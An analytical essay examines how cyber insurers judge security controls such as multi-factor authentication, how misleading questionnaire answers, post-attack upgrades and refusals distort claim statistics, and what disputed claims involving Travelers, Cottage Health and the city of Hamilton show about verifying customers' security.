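An insurer that only wants an accurate price need not worry much about whether a control prevents claims, because a sign of competence predicts them either way. The cause matters a great deal once the insurer wants to make customers safer. In *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to American state insurance regulators, Seymour and Woods (2024) say that correlation is fine for passive insurance but that insurers need to understand causes before offering discounts. One example is the 13% for firms that rehearse their response to a breach. Marsh McLennan thinks that rehearsals lead firms to improve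 their other defences, which is plausible. But if insurers took 13% off the premium for holding one, badly run firms could spend an afternoon on a rehearsal and collect the discount without becoming safer. Rehearsals would then no longer indicate a well-run firm, and insurers would need a different question to identify such firms.

### Controls that firms add after an attack

Good controls can look useless or even harmful if organisations report them after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with an organisation of similar size in the same industry that had no known attack. In 2018 the future victims had an average of 2.43 security products and the others had 2.46. By 2022 the averages were 6.51 and 5.11. An analyst who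 compared the 2022 figures with the earlier attacks might conclude that security products make ransomware attacks more likely.

The difference in the total number of products could be due to chance, but the victims expanded the range of security functions they covered significantly more than the others did. The two groups were nearly equal in 2018, which suggests that an underwriter can't rely on a list of products to tell them apart. Still, 102 pairs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the products, and a list doesn't show whether a firewall is configured well.

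Marsh McLennan does not say whether each firm filled in its questionnaire before or after its claim. If some firms improved their security after a claim and then filled in the questionnaire, the published signal strengths are too low. Errors from competence make them too high, and nobody outside Marsh McLennan can work out which effect is larger.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by using an official survey of Israeli firms. They analysed 993 firms that knew about a June 2017 government directive on cyber defence. On average, these firms had 15 of the 20 controls in the survey, and 46% had dealt with an attack in the previous year. After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, each additional control was associated with an incident rate 2.3 percentage points higher.

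Gandal and colleagues needed a reason why some firms had more controls other than a recent attack. They used whether firms said they had fully implemented the directive, which was issued about two years before the period in which the survey counted attacks. Firms that said they had fully implemented it had 15.8 controls on average, and 42% had an incident. The others averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had an incident. If the extra 1.1 controls account for the whole seven-point gap, each control lowers the share of firms with an incident by about six percentage points. With adjustments, the estimate is 4.7 points.

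A second estimate covers six basic controls, including strong passwords, prompt updates and two-factor authentication. For the riskiest firms, which are large and sell online, having all six lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. This is the best evidence in the literature that a checklist of controls can measure something that prevents attacks, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% margin of error runs from a reduction of 81 percentage points to an increase of five.

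The method is also valid only if implementing the directive reduced incidents solely through the controls on the checklist. But a firm that works through a document of more than 140 pages probably also sets up its controls more carefully. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the directive had an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, because the firms that ignored the directive may have added their controls after an attack. But the gap could equally reflect differences in how carefully firms set up the same controls, which an insurer relying on the checklist would miss.

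Another problem for insurers is that the survey counted failed attacks as incidents if security staff had to deal with them. Only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm. Gandal and colleagues also draw no conclusions about particular controls. Their result supports a discount for a generally strong set of controls, which is roughly what the Lloyd's underwriters were already giving.

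### Applicants whom insurers had refused

Insurers' refusals can also distort the numbers. Marsh McLennan says that firms lacking any of its twelve key controls became more likely to be refused insurance as ransomware worsened. The firms that got insurance without a key control may therefore have been unusually safe in other ways.

Suppose MFA cuts every firm's yearly chance of a claim by 40%, from 5% to 3% for well-run firms and from 15% to 9% for badly run ones. An insurer accepts any firm with MFA, but accepts a firm without it only if the firm is well run. If half of the insurer's customers with MFA are well run, customers with MFA have an average claim rate of 6%, compared with 5% for customers without it. The signal strength of MFA is then 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, close to the 0.84 and 0.85 that Marsh McLennan found for two of its MFA questions.

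The figures in this example are invented, and nobody has shown that this happened in 2021, but the example shows that a control can prevent two claims in five and still look harmful in an insurer's files. Seymour and Woods describe the general problem. Once insurers detect a strong predictor, they avoid the firms that do badly on it or make them adopt the control, which changes the effect in later data. An insurer that stopped asking for MFA because of a signal strength of 0.84 might see its claims rise the following year.

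### Why MFA protects accounts better than firms

The weak results for MFA seem at odds with those of a study by Microsoft, which sells MFA. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many accounts in the whole population attackers had compromised. The estimates were 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

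Users with MFA may be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of that reduction. A second test largely avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had the real password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's own app. Microsoft has an interest in these results, but an attacker who already has the password is a very direct test of MFA.

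However, a firm has many accounts, and an attacker may need only one. If Microsoft's rates apply to each account at a firm with 1,000 accounts, all with MFA, the chance that attackers get into at least one during the study period is about 8%. The chance rises to 44% if 50 accounts lack MFA, and a break-in is practically certain if no account has it. The firm with 50 unprotected accounts could easily answer yes to a question about MFA, as could the fully protected firm. The difference in their risk may be larger than these figures suggest, because the calculation treats attacks as random, while real attackers look for forgotten accounts.

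Many cyber claims also don't involve a stolen password. In At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), financial fraud made up roughly 30% of incidents for the third year running, much of it by email. An employee who pays a forged invoice has logged in properly, so MFA helps only if the fraud began with a hijacked mailbox. Attackers can also get in through a flaw in the firm's software without logging in.

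Woods and Seymour suggest two reasons for the difference between accounts and firms. Large organisations may lose some of the protection by introducing MFA unevenly, and Marsh McLennan's clients may face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft account does. Meyer and colleagues cite a Google study of personal accounts in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack but only 76% of targeted ones. If 40% of a firm's claims would begin with a stolen password, and MFA stops 76% of those, claims fall by 30% and the signal strength is 1 ÷ 0.696, or about 1.44. The exact match with Marsh McLennan's figure for full MFA is luck, since the 40% is a guess. But both studies can be right, because MFA can protect an account almost perfectly and still justify only a modest discount for the firm.

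### Other insurers' claims and the move to VPNs

Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in its findings too, because it advises clients on security and was building the results into a model of cyber losses. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk, although its analysts had found only a correlation. But it published the low scores for MFA even though it had told clients to adopt that control.

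Woods and Seymour's review is independent of Marsh McLennan but not of the industry, since both have positions at Coalition. They found that the best predictors were a firm's attack surface (how much of its system outsiders can reach) and how quickly it patches. Managing both is routine work for an IT department, which made Woods and Seymour more confident in the evidence, because companies that sell security products had little reason to invent it.

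Very little of this evidence comes from questionnaires, though. Of the seven studies by insurers, brokers and security-rating firms that Seymour and Woods list, only Marsh McLennan's relied on questionnaires alone. At-Bay's combined questionnaires with outside scans, and the other five used only scans. A firm's own statement about its patching may therefore not predict claims, even if there is good evidence that patching itself does.

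Some of the strongest results are about products instead of controls. In At-Bay's data, firms that ran their own Microsoft Exchange email servers had a claim frequency of 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for firms using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for those using Google's. Coalition found that firms using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. An underwriter can ask about either in one line, and most applicants will know which email system they use. The product may not be the cause of the extra claims, since firms that still run their own servers often have old, complicated systems that are hard to move.

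The most recent claims show how quickly a predictor can change. A virtual private network (VPN) lets employees connect to the company's network from outside. Help Net Security reports that attackers got in through VPNs in 38% of At-Bay's ransomware intrusions in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, counting only cases where At-Bay could identify the entry route. One criminal group, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. An insurer that used 2023 claims to decide how much each control should count would probably have given VPNs too little weight by 2025.

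The 73% share of intrusions would mean little if 73% of customers used VPNs. At-Bay had compared claim rates in 2024 and found that firms using either of two self-managed VPN products were eleven times as likely to make a claim as firms with a cloud-based VPN or none. At-Bay now says that attackers increasingly choose victims by their systems rather than their revenue or industry. If so, security questions have become more useful for pricing than they were in the 2021 Canadian survey, where size and industry dominated. At-Bay has a reason to stress this because it offers policyholders security advice, but its claims data are consistent with it. The eleven-fold difference will probably not last, because once insurers charge enough to move customers off those two products, criminals will have to look for another way in.

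## Whether the answers are true and what checking them adds

Marsh McLennan's signal strengths compare firms by what they said about their controls. If some of the firms that reported having MFA did not have it, the comparison understates how useful MFA is. An insurer that relies on such answers will undervalue the control and overcharge the firms that have it.

### Four ways an answer goes wrong

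Suppose the online retailer tells its insurer that a person approves every refund above $200. The statement could be false for any of these reasons:

- The retailer is lying to get the lower premium.
- It has misunderstood the question. A clerk reads a summary of the week's refunds every Friday, and the retailer thinks this counts as approval.
- It has the control in only some places. A person approves refunds from the agent on the website, but not from the agent that answers the phone.
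- The control lapses later. The answer was true on the day the retailer signed the form, and in the spring an engineer turned the step off.

The threat of losing cover deters only deliberate lies. Clearer questions would prevent some misunderstandings, and asking what share of refunds are approved by a person would show whether that control is only partly used. Someone has to check again after the policy is sold to find out whether a control has lapsed.

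### What false answers do to a price

Suppose a control cuts a firm's yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 10% to 4%, and 60 of an insurer's 100 applicants have it. If everyone answers correctly, the signal strength is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. If 20 of the other 40 firms wrongly say yes, the claim rate among firms answering yes is

(60 × 4% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 80 = 5.5%

The signal strength drops to about 1.8. Firms that answer yes now have an average expected loss of $55,000 a year, so the 60 that really have the control each pay for $15,000 of other firms' risk.

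If the insurer checks the answers and only four firms still pass with a false yes, the claim rate among the 64 firms that pass is 4.375%, the signal strength recovers to about 2.3, and the expected loss per firm falls to $43,750. Each firm that passes saves $11,250, which is the most it should be willing to pay for checking. But the insurer has to check 80 firms to pass 64, so each check can cost at most $9,000. For smaller firms facing a $100,000 loss, the limit is $900.

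An outside scan often costs much less than a proper audit. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) reports quotes of $5,000 to $100,000 for information security audits. Of the nine British underwriters interviewed for the paper, eight used self-reported application forms, seven telephoned applicants, three used external audits and only one used on-site audits.

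Better pricing doesn't prevent any losses by itself. The 16 firms that fail the check each pay for $45,000 more in expected losses, and the total equals what the other 64 save. If those 16 firms then install the control, their combined expected losses fall by $960,000 a year. A check is therefore worth much more to an insurer that can get customers to install missing controls.

This example assumes that firms giving false answers are no riskier than other firms without the control, but they may be riskier. Suppose the 20 firms that wrongly say yes are careless and have a 15% chance of a loss, while the 20 that admit to lacking the control are careful and have a 5% chance. The claim rate is then 6.75% for firms answering yes and 5% for firms answering no. The signal strength is 0.74, so an excellent control looks harmful. This could also explain the scores below 1 that Marsh McLennan found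 for two of its MFA questions.

### Three disputed claims

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a cyber policy from the insurer Travelers in April 2022, paying $22,193 for a $1 million limit. Its president had signed a separate form attesting that ICS required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for web email, all remote access and administrators' access to its servers. The president also confirmed having had help from the person in charge of IT security. Ransomware hit ICS 51 days after the policy began. *Cyber Insurance, Rescission, and Damages Exposure* (Dedman, 2023) describes the court filings that followed, in which Travelers alleged that its investigation found MFA only on the firewall.

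Travelers had reasons to ask more questions before it sold the policy. When asked about MFA for remote access, ICS had answered "N/A" on the main application but "yes" on the attestation. It had also disclosed a 2020 ransomware attack and said it had improved its security since. The attackers had used an administrator's username and password, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). A phone call about the conflicting answers might have uncovered the problem.

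No court decided whether ICS had lied. Seven weeks after Travelers sued, the two companies agreed to treat the policy as void "from its inception" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The president may have known the answers were false. But a manager could also give false answers by mistake, believing that MFA on the firewall protects everything behind it, or ticking every box after hearing "we have MFA" from the IT department.

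In the other well-known case, Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital network, to recover what it had spent on a lawsuit by Cottage's patients. The patients alleged that the records of about 32,500 people had been open to anyone on the internet for eight weeks in 2013. Columbia had paid $4.125 million to settle, plus more than $1 million in legal and other costs.

Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) compares Cottage's answers with what the insurer says it found. Cottage said it replaced factory default settings, but Columbia says one server had kept, since installation, a default setting that let anyone connect anonymously. Cottage said it installed security patches within 30 days, but some of its software was allegedly so old that patches no longer existed. Cottage also said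 it reassessed its risks every year, but Columbia says Cottage reviewed its security policies every three years.

These are one side's allegations. A court dismissed Columbia's first lawsuit in 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. It did not rule on the exclusion at the centre of the case (Business Insurance, 2015). But the question about default settings concerns hardening, which was the strongest predictor in Marsh McLennan's 2023 study. Cottage would have counted among the 96% of firms in that study that answered yes.

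Columbia's policy also excluded losses from any failure to "continuously implement" the controls listed in the application, so a hospital could answer truthfully in October, fall behind on patches by March and lose its cover. The exclusion did not apply when an employee bypassed a control by mistake or without permission. Under that wording, the retailer might still be covered if its engineer had turned off the approval step without asking anyone, but not if a manager had told the engineer to.

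Cottage also said that it audited its suppliers yearly and required them to have enough money or insurance to pay for a breach. Columbia alleges that the supplier involved in this breach had neither. A retailer that answers questions about its model provider is in a similar position, but is even less able to inspect the provider's systems.

An insurer refused to pay a $5 million claim from the Canadian city of Hamilton because the city had not fully introduced MFA, according to the local broadcaster CHCH. The policy excluded losses whose root cause was the absence of MFA, Global News (2025) reported. Ransomware had hit the city in February 2024, and recovery had cost 18.3 million Canadian dollars by July 2025. City staff had known about the MFA requirement since autumn 2022 and had started a pilot in a few departments, according to CBC Hamilton. The city's acting chief information officer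 said the attack would have succeeded even with MFA. But an outside review found that the refusal matched the policy, CP24 (2025) reported.

Hamilton's insurer relied on a policy condition, so it didn't need to show that the city had given a false answer. This is simpler for the insurer than arguing about what an applicant meant by "yes", but it is harsher on customers, who can lose cover even if they answered honestly.

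### Cancelling the policy after the loss

Travelers and Columbia both asked for rescission, which cancels a policy as if it had never existed. The insurer normally returns the premium and owes nothing for any claim, even one unrelated to the false answer. Hamilton's insurer instead refused a single claim under an exclusion, which leaves the rest of the policy in force.

Miller Nash's *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)* explains how the rules for rescinding a policy differ between American states. In most states, the insurer has to prove that the false information was material, meaning that it could have affected the price or the decision to offer cover, and that the insurer relied on it. Some states also require proof that the applicant meant to deceive. In a Virginia case, a medical clinic answered "no" when asked whether regulators had ever investigated any of its staff.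 It knew of an investigation but said it didn't know the details, and an appeals court held that the false answer alone justified rescission.

A badly written question can protect the policyholder. A New York insurer's question about fire safety was only a phrase with no verb, "any uncorrected fire code violations". Five witnesses understood it in five different ways, and the insurer lost. Questions about AI agents are likely to produce more of these disputes, since "human oversight" could mean approving each action or briefly checking a dashboard once a week.

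Even when rescission succeeds, it comes after the damage. Travelers did not have to pay for the attack on ICS, so ICS had to pay for it instead. If ICS had owed money to customers, those customers would have had to collect from a company that had just lost its insurance. Cottage's patients avoided that problem because Columbia paid the settlement before trying to get the money back.

Rescission may also give an insurer a reason not to check answers before selling a policy. In the earlier example, 80 firms said yes, 20 of them wrongly. An insurer that verifies every answer in advance needs $40,000 from each of the 60 firms that have the control, just to cover their claims. A rival could instead check nothing in advance, investigate every claim at $25,000 each, and rescind whenever the answer was false. It would collect premiums from all 80 firms, pay the claims of only 60, and refund about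 two premiums a year. It could break even at about $32,000 per firm, so even honest firms would prefer its lower price.

The other 20 firms are paying for policies that the insurer will rescind when they file a claim, and some of them don't know it. A real insurer couldn't rescind this reliably, because state laws differ, and brokers would eventually steer clients away from it. But it can still make more money by finding a customer's mistake after a loss than by pointing it out beforehand.

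### When auditing a claimant pays

Panda and colleagues use a game to work out how often an insurer should investigate. Some policyholders have invested in a control and others have not, but any of them can claim a discount for it, and the insurer grants the discount without checking. If a firm with the discount later suffers a loss, the insurer decides whether to audit it. An audit that finds no control lets the insurer refuse the claim. It is therefore worth doing when

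chance that the answer was false × size of the claim > cost of the audit

Panda and colleagues took their numbers from American insurers' rate filings and a database of cyber incidents. An information company with $40 million in revenue would pay $3,630 a year, with discounts of up to 25%. It would have a 1.5% yearly chance of a data breach, with a median loss of $170,000. Even the cheapest audit, at $5,000, costs more than the premium. If the insurer audits only firms that make claims, the average cost is at most $75 per policy (1.5% × $5,000), which makes it attractive to wait for a claim before auditing.

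If the insurer never audits, every firm will take the discount. If it audits every claimant, nobody will lie and it will waste its money on honest firms. The stable outcome is usually in between, with some firms lying and the insurer auditing some of their claims. Panda and colleagues calculate the share of firms without the control that falsely claim it as

δ = a ÷ ((1 − φ) × l)

where *a* is the cost of an audit, *l* is the loss and φ is the share of firms that have the control. With φ at 60% and a $5,000 audit, 7.4% of the firms without the control lie. (Their derivation includes the cost of auditing firms that never took the discount, although the insurer has no reason to audit those firms. Without that cost, the share is 4.5%.)

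The insurer also has to audit often enough that lying doesn't pay. For a firm that cares only about its average costs, the required audit rate is the discount divided by the expected loss. With the full 25% discount, the insurer must audit $908 ÷ (1.5% × $170,000), or about 36%, of claimants who have the discount. With a 5% discount, the rate falls to 7%. A larger discount leads to more audits but not to more lies. Firms lie less when audits are cheaper or the losses at stake are larger.

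If an audit costs $100,000, the model predicts that the insurer will never audit and every firm will take the discount. Since 40% of firms lack the control, auditing a firm that takes the discount would save an average of 40% × $170,000 = $68,000, which is less than the audit costs.

That prediction is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out what the insurer can learn from the loss itself. The better a control works, the more suspicious an insurer should be when a firm that reported having it makes a claim. Panda and colleagues use an estimate that a firewall reduces losses by 80%. If so, firms without one suffer five times as many breaches, and they make up 77% of the claimants when every firm says it has a firewall. Auditing a claimant then saves about $131,000 on average, so even a $100,000 audit is worth the cost. With this correction, about 43% of the firms without a firewall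 would lie about having one, instead of all of them.

The model's other weakness is that it treats every false answer as a choice, although Panda and colleagues include careless firms as well as fraudulent ones. Audits after claims may not have deterred many liars, at least in 2019. Panda and colleagues knew of only one insurer that had refused a claim because of false answers, in the Cottage case, and inferred that most insurers never audited. They acknowledged that other refusals might have ended in private settlements.

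### What attestation did at hospitals

A US federal programme rewarded hospitals for "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting patients' data. As Spearman explains in *Meaningful Use Audit Outcomes*, hospitals that attested to meeting the programme's standards received significant incentive payments. Like applicants for insurance, they had a financial reason to say they met the standards.

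Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that did not, then compared how their breaches changed. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff increased at first and fell later. Attestation had no apparent link with deliberate breaches by insiders.

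The improvement against outsiders suggests that an attestation can be worth something. It would also be consistent with hospitals improving their security to qualify for the money and then turning their attention elsewhere. The early increase in accidental breaches might have come from staff learning new record systems, or from hospitals getting better at noticing mistakes. Either way, an insurer that priced all breaches from a single yes answer would have mispriced some of them. The programme also audited hospitals that had attested, so its results may be better than an insurer could expect from an unchecked form.

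*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examines why security spending seems to help some hospitals and not others, using data on more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It distinguishes substantive adoption, where staff use a practice in their daily work, from symbolic adoption, where a hospital has the practice mainly to satisfy outsiders, which it compares to putting a burglar alarm sticker on a house with no alarm.

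Security investments reduced breaches over time only among the substantive adopters. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older hospitals that belonged to smaller systems and were run for profit or by religious organisations. An insurer could use these traits to decide whose answers to check first, though it would be unfair to assume from them alone that a particular hospital's adoption was symbolic.

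However, Angst and colleagues inferred symbolic adoption rather than observing it directly. They used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups, partly by how their breach risk changed over the years, and then interpreted one group as symbolic. Because breaches helped define the groups, the difference in their breach records is unsurprising. The study shows that hospitals with the same security products can have very different results, but it is weaker evidence that symbolic adoption is the reason. The hospitals might instead have differed in the skill of their IT staff.

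### Scans, audits and certificates

The court cases give some idea of what each kind of check would have found.

| Check | Cottage's open server | Missing MFA inside ICS | An approval step that the retailer turns off in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed questionnaire | Missed it | Missed it | Misses it until renewal, if not longer |
| Outside scan | Would probably have found it | Would probably have missed it | Misses it |
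| Audit before the sale | Should have found it | Should have found it | Misses it |
| Data feed from the customer's systems | Only if it covered that server | Should have found it | Could find it the same day |
| Investigation after a claim | Found it too late | Found it too late | Finds it too late |

An outside scan could easily have checked Cottage's server, because anyone on the internet could connect to it and Google had indexed the records. Checking administrators' logins inside ICS that way would have been much harder. A refund agent's approval step is more like those logins, so scanning will probably do less for agent insurance than it has for cyber insurance.

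An interview costs less than an audit and can clear up some misunderstandings. The British insurance professionals in Nurse and colleagues' focus group paid attention to how rigorously a client's head of security answered questions and whether the answers reflected current technology. One of them thought such impressions were "at least as important as the quantifiable stuff". The group also used scans from rating companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard. A breach specialist wanted to see reports from clients' outside testers, though insurers might not fully trust reports they had not commissioned.

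The best evidence that scans predict claims comes from two insurers, Coalition and At-Bay. Their findings are about unsupported software and VPNs, which an outsider can often see. Neither insurer's findings show that a scan predicts claims better than a truthful answer to the same question. For email systems and VPNs, the main advantage of scanning may be that the insurer doesn't have to rely on someone in the finance department to know which product the firm uses.

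Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering five basic kinds of control, could help show what an audit adds. Firms get the ordinary certificate by answering a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests their systems. If an insurer published separate claim rates for the two certificates, adjusted for size and industry, the difference would give at least a rough estimate of what the testing adds.

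The British government has promoted the scheme with its best-known statistic, that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure does not separate the effect of the questionnaire from that of the test. It is also suspiciously large, because it implies a signal strength of 12.5, more than twice what Marsh McLennan found for hardening. In the worked example, even perfect checking raises the signal strength only from 1.8 to 2.5. Much of the 92% probably reflects how careful certified firms are in general.

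American defence contractors have also had to score their own compliance with a federal security standard, and the Pentagon has been introducing outside assessments for many of those that handle sensitive information. Comparing contractors' own scores with the assessors' would show how much contractors overrate themselves. An insurer would still need data on the contractors' losses, because an accurate compliance score might predict breaches no better than an inflated one.

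Nobody seems to have published a study that gave the same firms a questionnaire, a scan and an audit, and then counted their losses. None of the seven industry studies that Seymour and Woods list used audits. An insurer could start smaller by auditing 100 randomly chosen customers who answered yes. This would cost at least $500,000 and would estimate the share of false answers to within about ten percentage points. A reinsurer or a group of insurers could afford that.

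### Companies that are sure about their agents

A survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, reported in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026), suggests that self-assessment may be even less reliable for AI agents. Of those who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported a security incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. If an insurer had treated confidence as a control, the control's signal strength would have been 17 ÷ 49, or about 0.35, and the insurer would have given the discount to the organisations most likely to report an incident.

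The security company RSA, which paid for the survey, suggests that some organisations became confident because they invested in security after an incident, or that they are more confident than their actual control justifies. It seems at least as likely that the 17% figure partly reflects ignorance, because an organisation that cannot find its agents cannot count their incidents. RSA sells products for controlling who and what can log in to a company's systems, and it benefits if insurers demand more proof.

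RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, wants underwriters to ask for evidence instead of ratings. For the retailer's approval step, the evidence could be a list of last month's refunds above $200, taken directly from the payment system, with each approver's name and the time of approval. An underwriter could read it in a few minutes and see whether the phone agent's refunds had approvals too, and whether the clerk approved them before the money went out or afterwards, on Friday afternoon.

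## Whether cyber insurers made their customers safer

To oversee its customers, an insurer has to change what they do as well as verify their answers on its form. Verification alone can leave them as exposed to attack as before. Cyber insurers had their best chance to do this after 2020, when ransomware losses led them to demand multi-factor authentication (MFA) and other controls. But an insurer's claims can fall after it makes such demands even if nobody becomes safer.

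Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms. Half are careful and have a 2% yearly chance of a break-in, and half are careless and have a 6% chance. The insurer expects 40 claims a year.

| What the insurer does | Its claim rate | Yearly break-ins at the 1,000 firms | Extra break-ins elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers everyone as they are | 4% | 40 | 0 |
| Refuses the careless firms | 2% | 40 | 0 |
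| Makes the careless firms as safe as the careful ones | 2% | 20 | 0 |
| Does the same, but criminals move on to other firms | 2% | 20 | 15 |

An insurer can halve its claim rate by refusing the careless firms, but this prevents no break-ins. Making those firms safer prevents 20, though if the criminals break into 15 other firms instead, there are only five fewer break-ins overall. Nobody can tell from the insurer's claim rate which of these happened.

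### The market before the ransomware losses

Woods and Moore interviewed nine Lloyd's underwriters at a time when insurers were offering more cover than customers wanted to buy. Brokers for large clients often skipped the application form and arranged a meeting instead. Some of the underwriters' questions went unanswered, and one interviewee said a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

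After the sale, customers had little extra reason to follow their own security rules, because few contracts made cover depend on doing so. The exclusion that Columbia Casualty used against Cottage Health was rare, and many people in the industry thought someone should have negotiated it out of the contract. Many underwriters wanted the market to harden so that they could ask tougher questions. But premiums in California were still falling in 2019, the last year for which Woods and Moore had figures.

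MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) reached a similar verdict in *Cyber insurance and the cyber security challenge*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, finding that insurers' contribution to better security was "more limited than policymakers and businesses might hope". Interviewees from government, industry and business consistently said the benefits had yet to fully appear. But insurers were increasingly offering security services that might help, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber insurance failing to live up to expectations*. The RUSI study came out in June 2021, too early to show much about whether the new requirements would work.

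### The sudden demand for controls

By the end of 2021, the median loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers was 76.9%, more than double the market's median in 2018. Pain and Romanosky report that premium rates rose in 2021 and 2022, and that much of the market's growth in those years came from higher prices rather than more coverage. Because coverage was scarce, insurers could turn away applicants they would once have accepted.

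In Pain and Romanosky's report, a contributor from the insurer Allianz Commercial describes two refusals. One applicant was a financial company with poor protection for its devices and network, and the other was an airport whose faults included having no MFA for remote access.

Refusals like these seem to have led companies to buy controls. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, another security company, 76% had increased their security spending to apply for insurance. Delinea and Sophos both benefit if insurers make customers buy security products. Still, the surveys are better evidence than a general rise in MFA use would be, because they connect the spending to insurance. But ransomware frightened companies as well as insurers, so some of the 76% would probably have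 spent the money within a year or two anyway.

Renewal dates could help separate the two causes. If an insurer started requiring MFA on 1 January 2021, customers whose policies renewed that month had to install it about eleven months before customers who renewed in December. Comparing the two groups during 2021 would show how much the requirement sped up MFA adoption and whether it prevented break-ins.

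The requirement did not work everywhere. The city of Hamilton knew about its insurer's MFA condition but had not finished meeting it when ransomware hit. Pain and Romanosky's report describes a more successful case, a veterinary medicine company that could get only limited cover because its security was weak. With its insurer's help, the company introduced outside monitoring for attacks and tighter control of administrators' accounts. An employee of the insurer Resilience provided this account and chose it as a success story, so it shows that insurers can improve a customer's security but not how often they do.

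### What happened when prices fell

Pain and Romanosky wrote in March 2026 that rates had been falling for two years. Trout and colleagues warn that competition in such a market weakens underwriters' power to make customers manage risk well. If the requirements had lasted only as long as the high prices, companies might have started to drop their controls.

Insurers don't seem to have relaxed their security requirements as prices fell. In Marsh McLennan's 2025 comparison, use of endpoint detection and response was still rising and multi-factor authentication (MFA) was close to universal. The Sophos survey also dates from after the price peak. Hamilton's insurer enforced its MFA condition over an attack in 2024, when rates were already falling.

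One likely reason is that a company whose staff are already used to MFA saves very little by switching it off. A short period of strict underwriting could therefore have a lasting effect. But adoption figures could stay high even if underwriters had relaxed their requirements. If 95% of applicants have MFA, an insurer that starts accepting the other 5% will barely change the total. A softer market is more likely to slow the spread of newer controls, such as phishing-resistant MFA, because an insurer that demands them while its rivals don't will lose customers.

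### Discounts and refusals

Trout and colleagues write that cyber insurers "routinely" give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. One of the three sources they cite supports the figure but not "routinely". In it, Panda and colleagues describe 25% as the largest discount and say individual underwriters decide case by case how much to give.

Many insurers' pricing formulas didn't allow a discount for good security. Woods and Moore report that Romanosky and colleagues studied 235 documents insurers had filed with American regulators and found that 45% of the pricing formulas ignored security. Swedish insurers told another researcher that good controls earn discounts, but many offered none in practice and thought discounts suited bigger clients.

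Most of that evidence is from before the ransomware losses. A newer study, which Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen summarises in Pain and Romanosky's report, used a large American broker's records of policies sold between 2019 and 2022. Companies' answers about their own security helped predict whether they got insurance, but security scores from outside rating companies did not. The scores also made no meaningful difference to premiums. Insurers mostly limited their risk by capping how much cover they sold, especially to large companies. Ning cautions that the outside scores may be available only to large insurers, and that rating companies sometimes revise them after an incident, which makes them less useful for underwriting.

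An insurer's refusal to cover a company can be much more persuasive than a discount. ICS, the manufacturer in the Travelers dispute, paid $22,193 for its policy, so a full 25% discount would have saved it about $5,500. If proper MFA costs a similar company $15,000 in the first year (an invented figure), the discount alone won't pay for it, even if premiums double. But suppose the company makes $100,000 of profit a year from a contract with a customer that requires its suppliers to carry cyber insurance. If no insurer will cover the company without MFA, it should spend the $15,000 to keep the contract.

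Pain and Romanosky say some companies buy cyber cover only because a contract requires it. Insurers' power over these companies comes largely from the customers who require the cover. If an insurer refuses to cover a company with no such contract, the company can go without insurance and may not change its security at all.

### The best insurers' loss ratios

Trout and colleagues offer more direct evidence that good insurers reduce losses. They compared loss ratios among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States. Between 2018 and 2024, the best quartile's loss ratios were consistently more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues infer that careful selection, required controls and advice to customers all had an effect, because accurate pricing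 alone could not explain such different results.

However, sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and worst. If all 20 had identical customers and prices, and luck alone made their yearly loss ratios vary with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the five luckiest would still have loss ratios about 34 points lower than the five unluckiest. Real insurers of this size may have enough customers for luck to matter less, but some of the 53-point gap is probably due to luck.

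The wider gap in 2020 is even weaker evidence. Suppose the best quarter of insurers had a loss ratio of 20% in 2019 and the worst quarter had 73%, which matches the observed gap of 53 points. If ransomware then raised every insurer's claims by 40%, the ratios would become 28% and 102%, and the gap would grow to 74 points. A 40% rise across the market would therefore explain the whole change, even if no insurer's controls worked better than another's.

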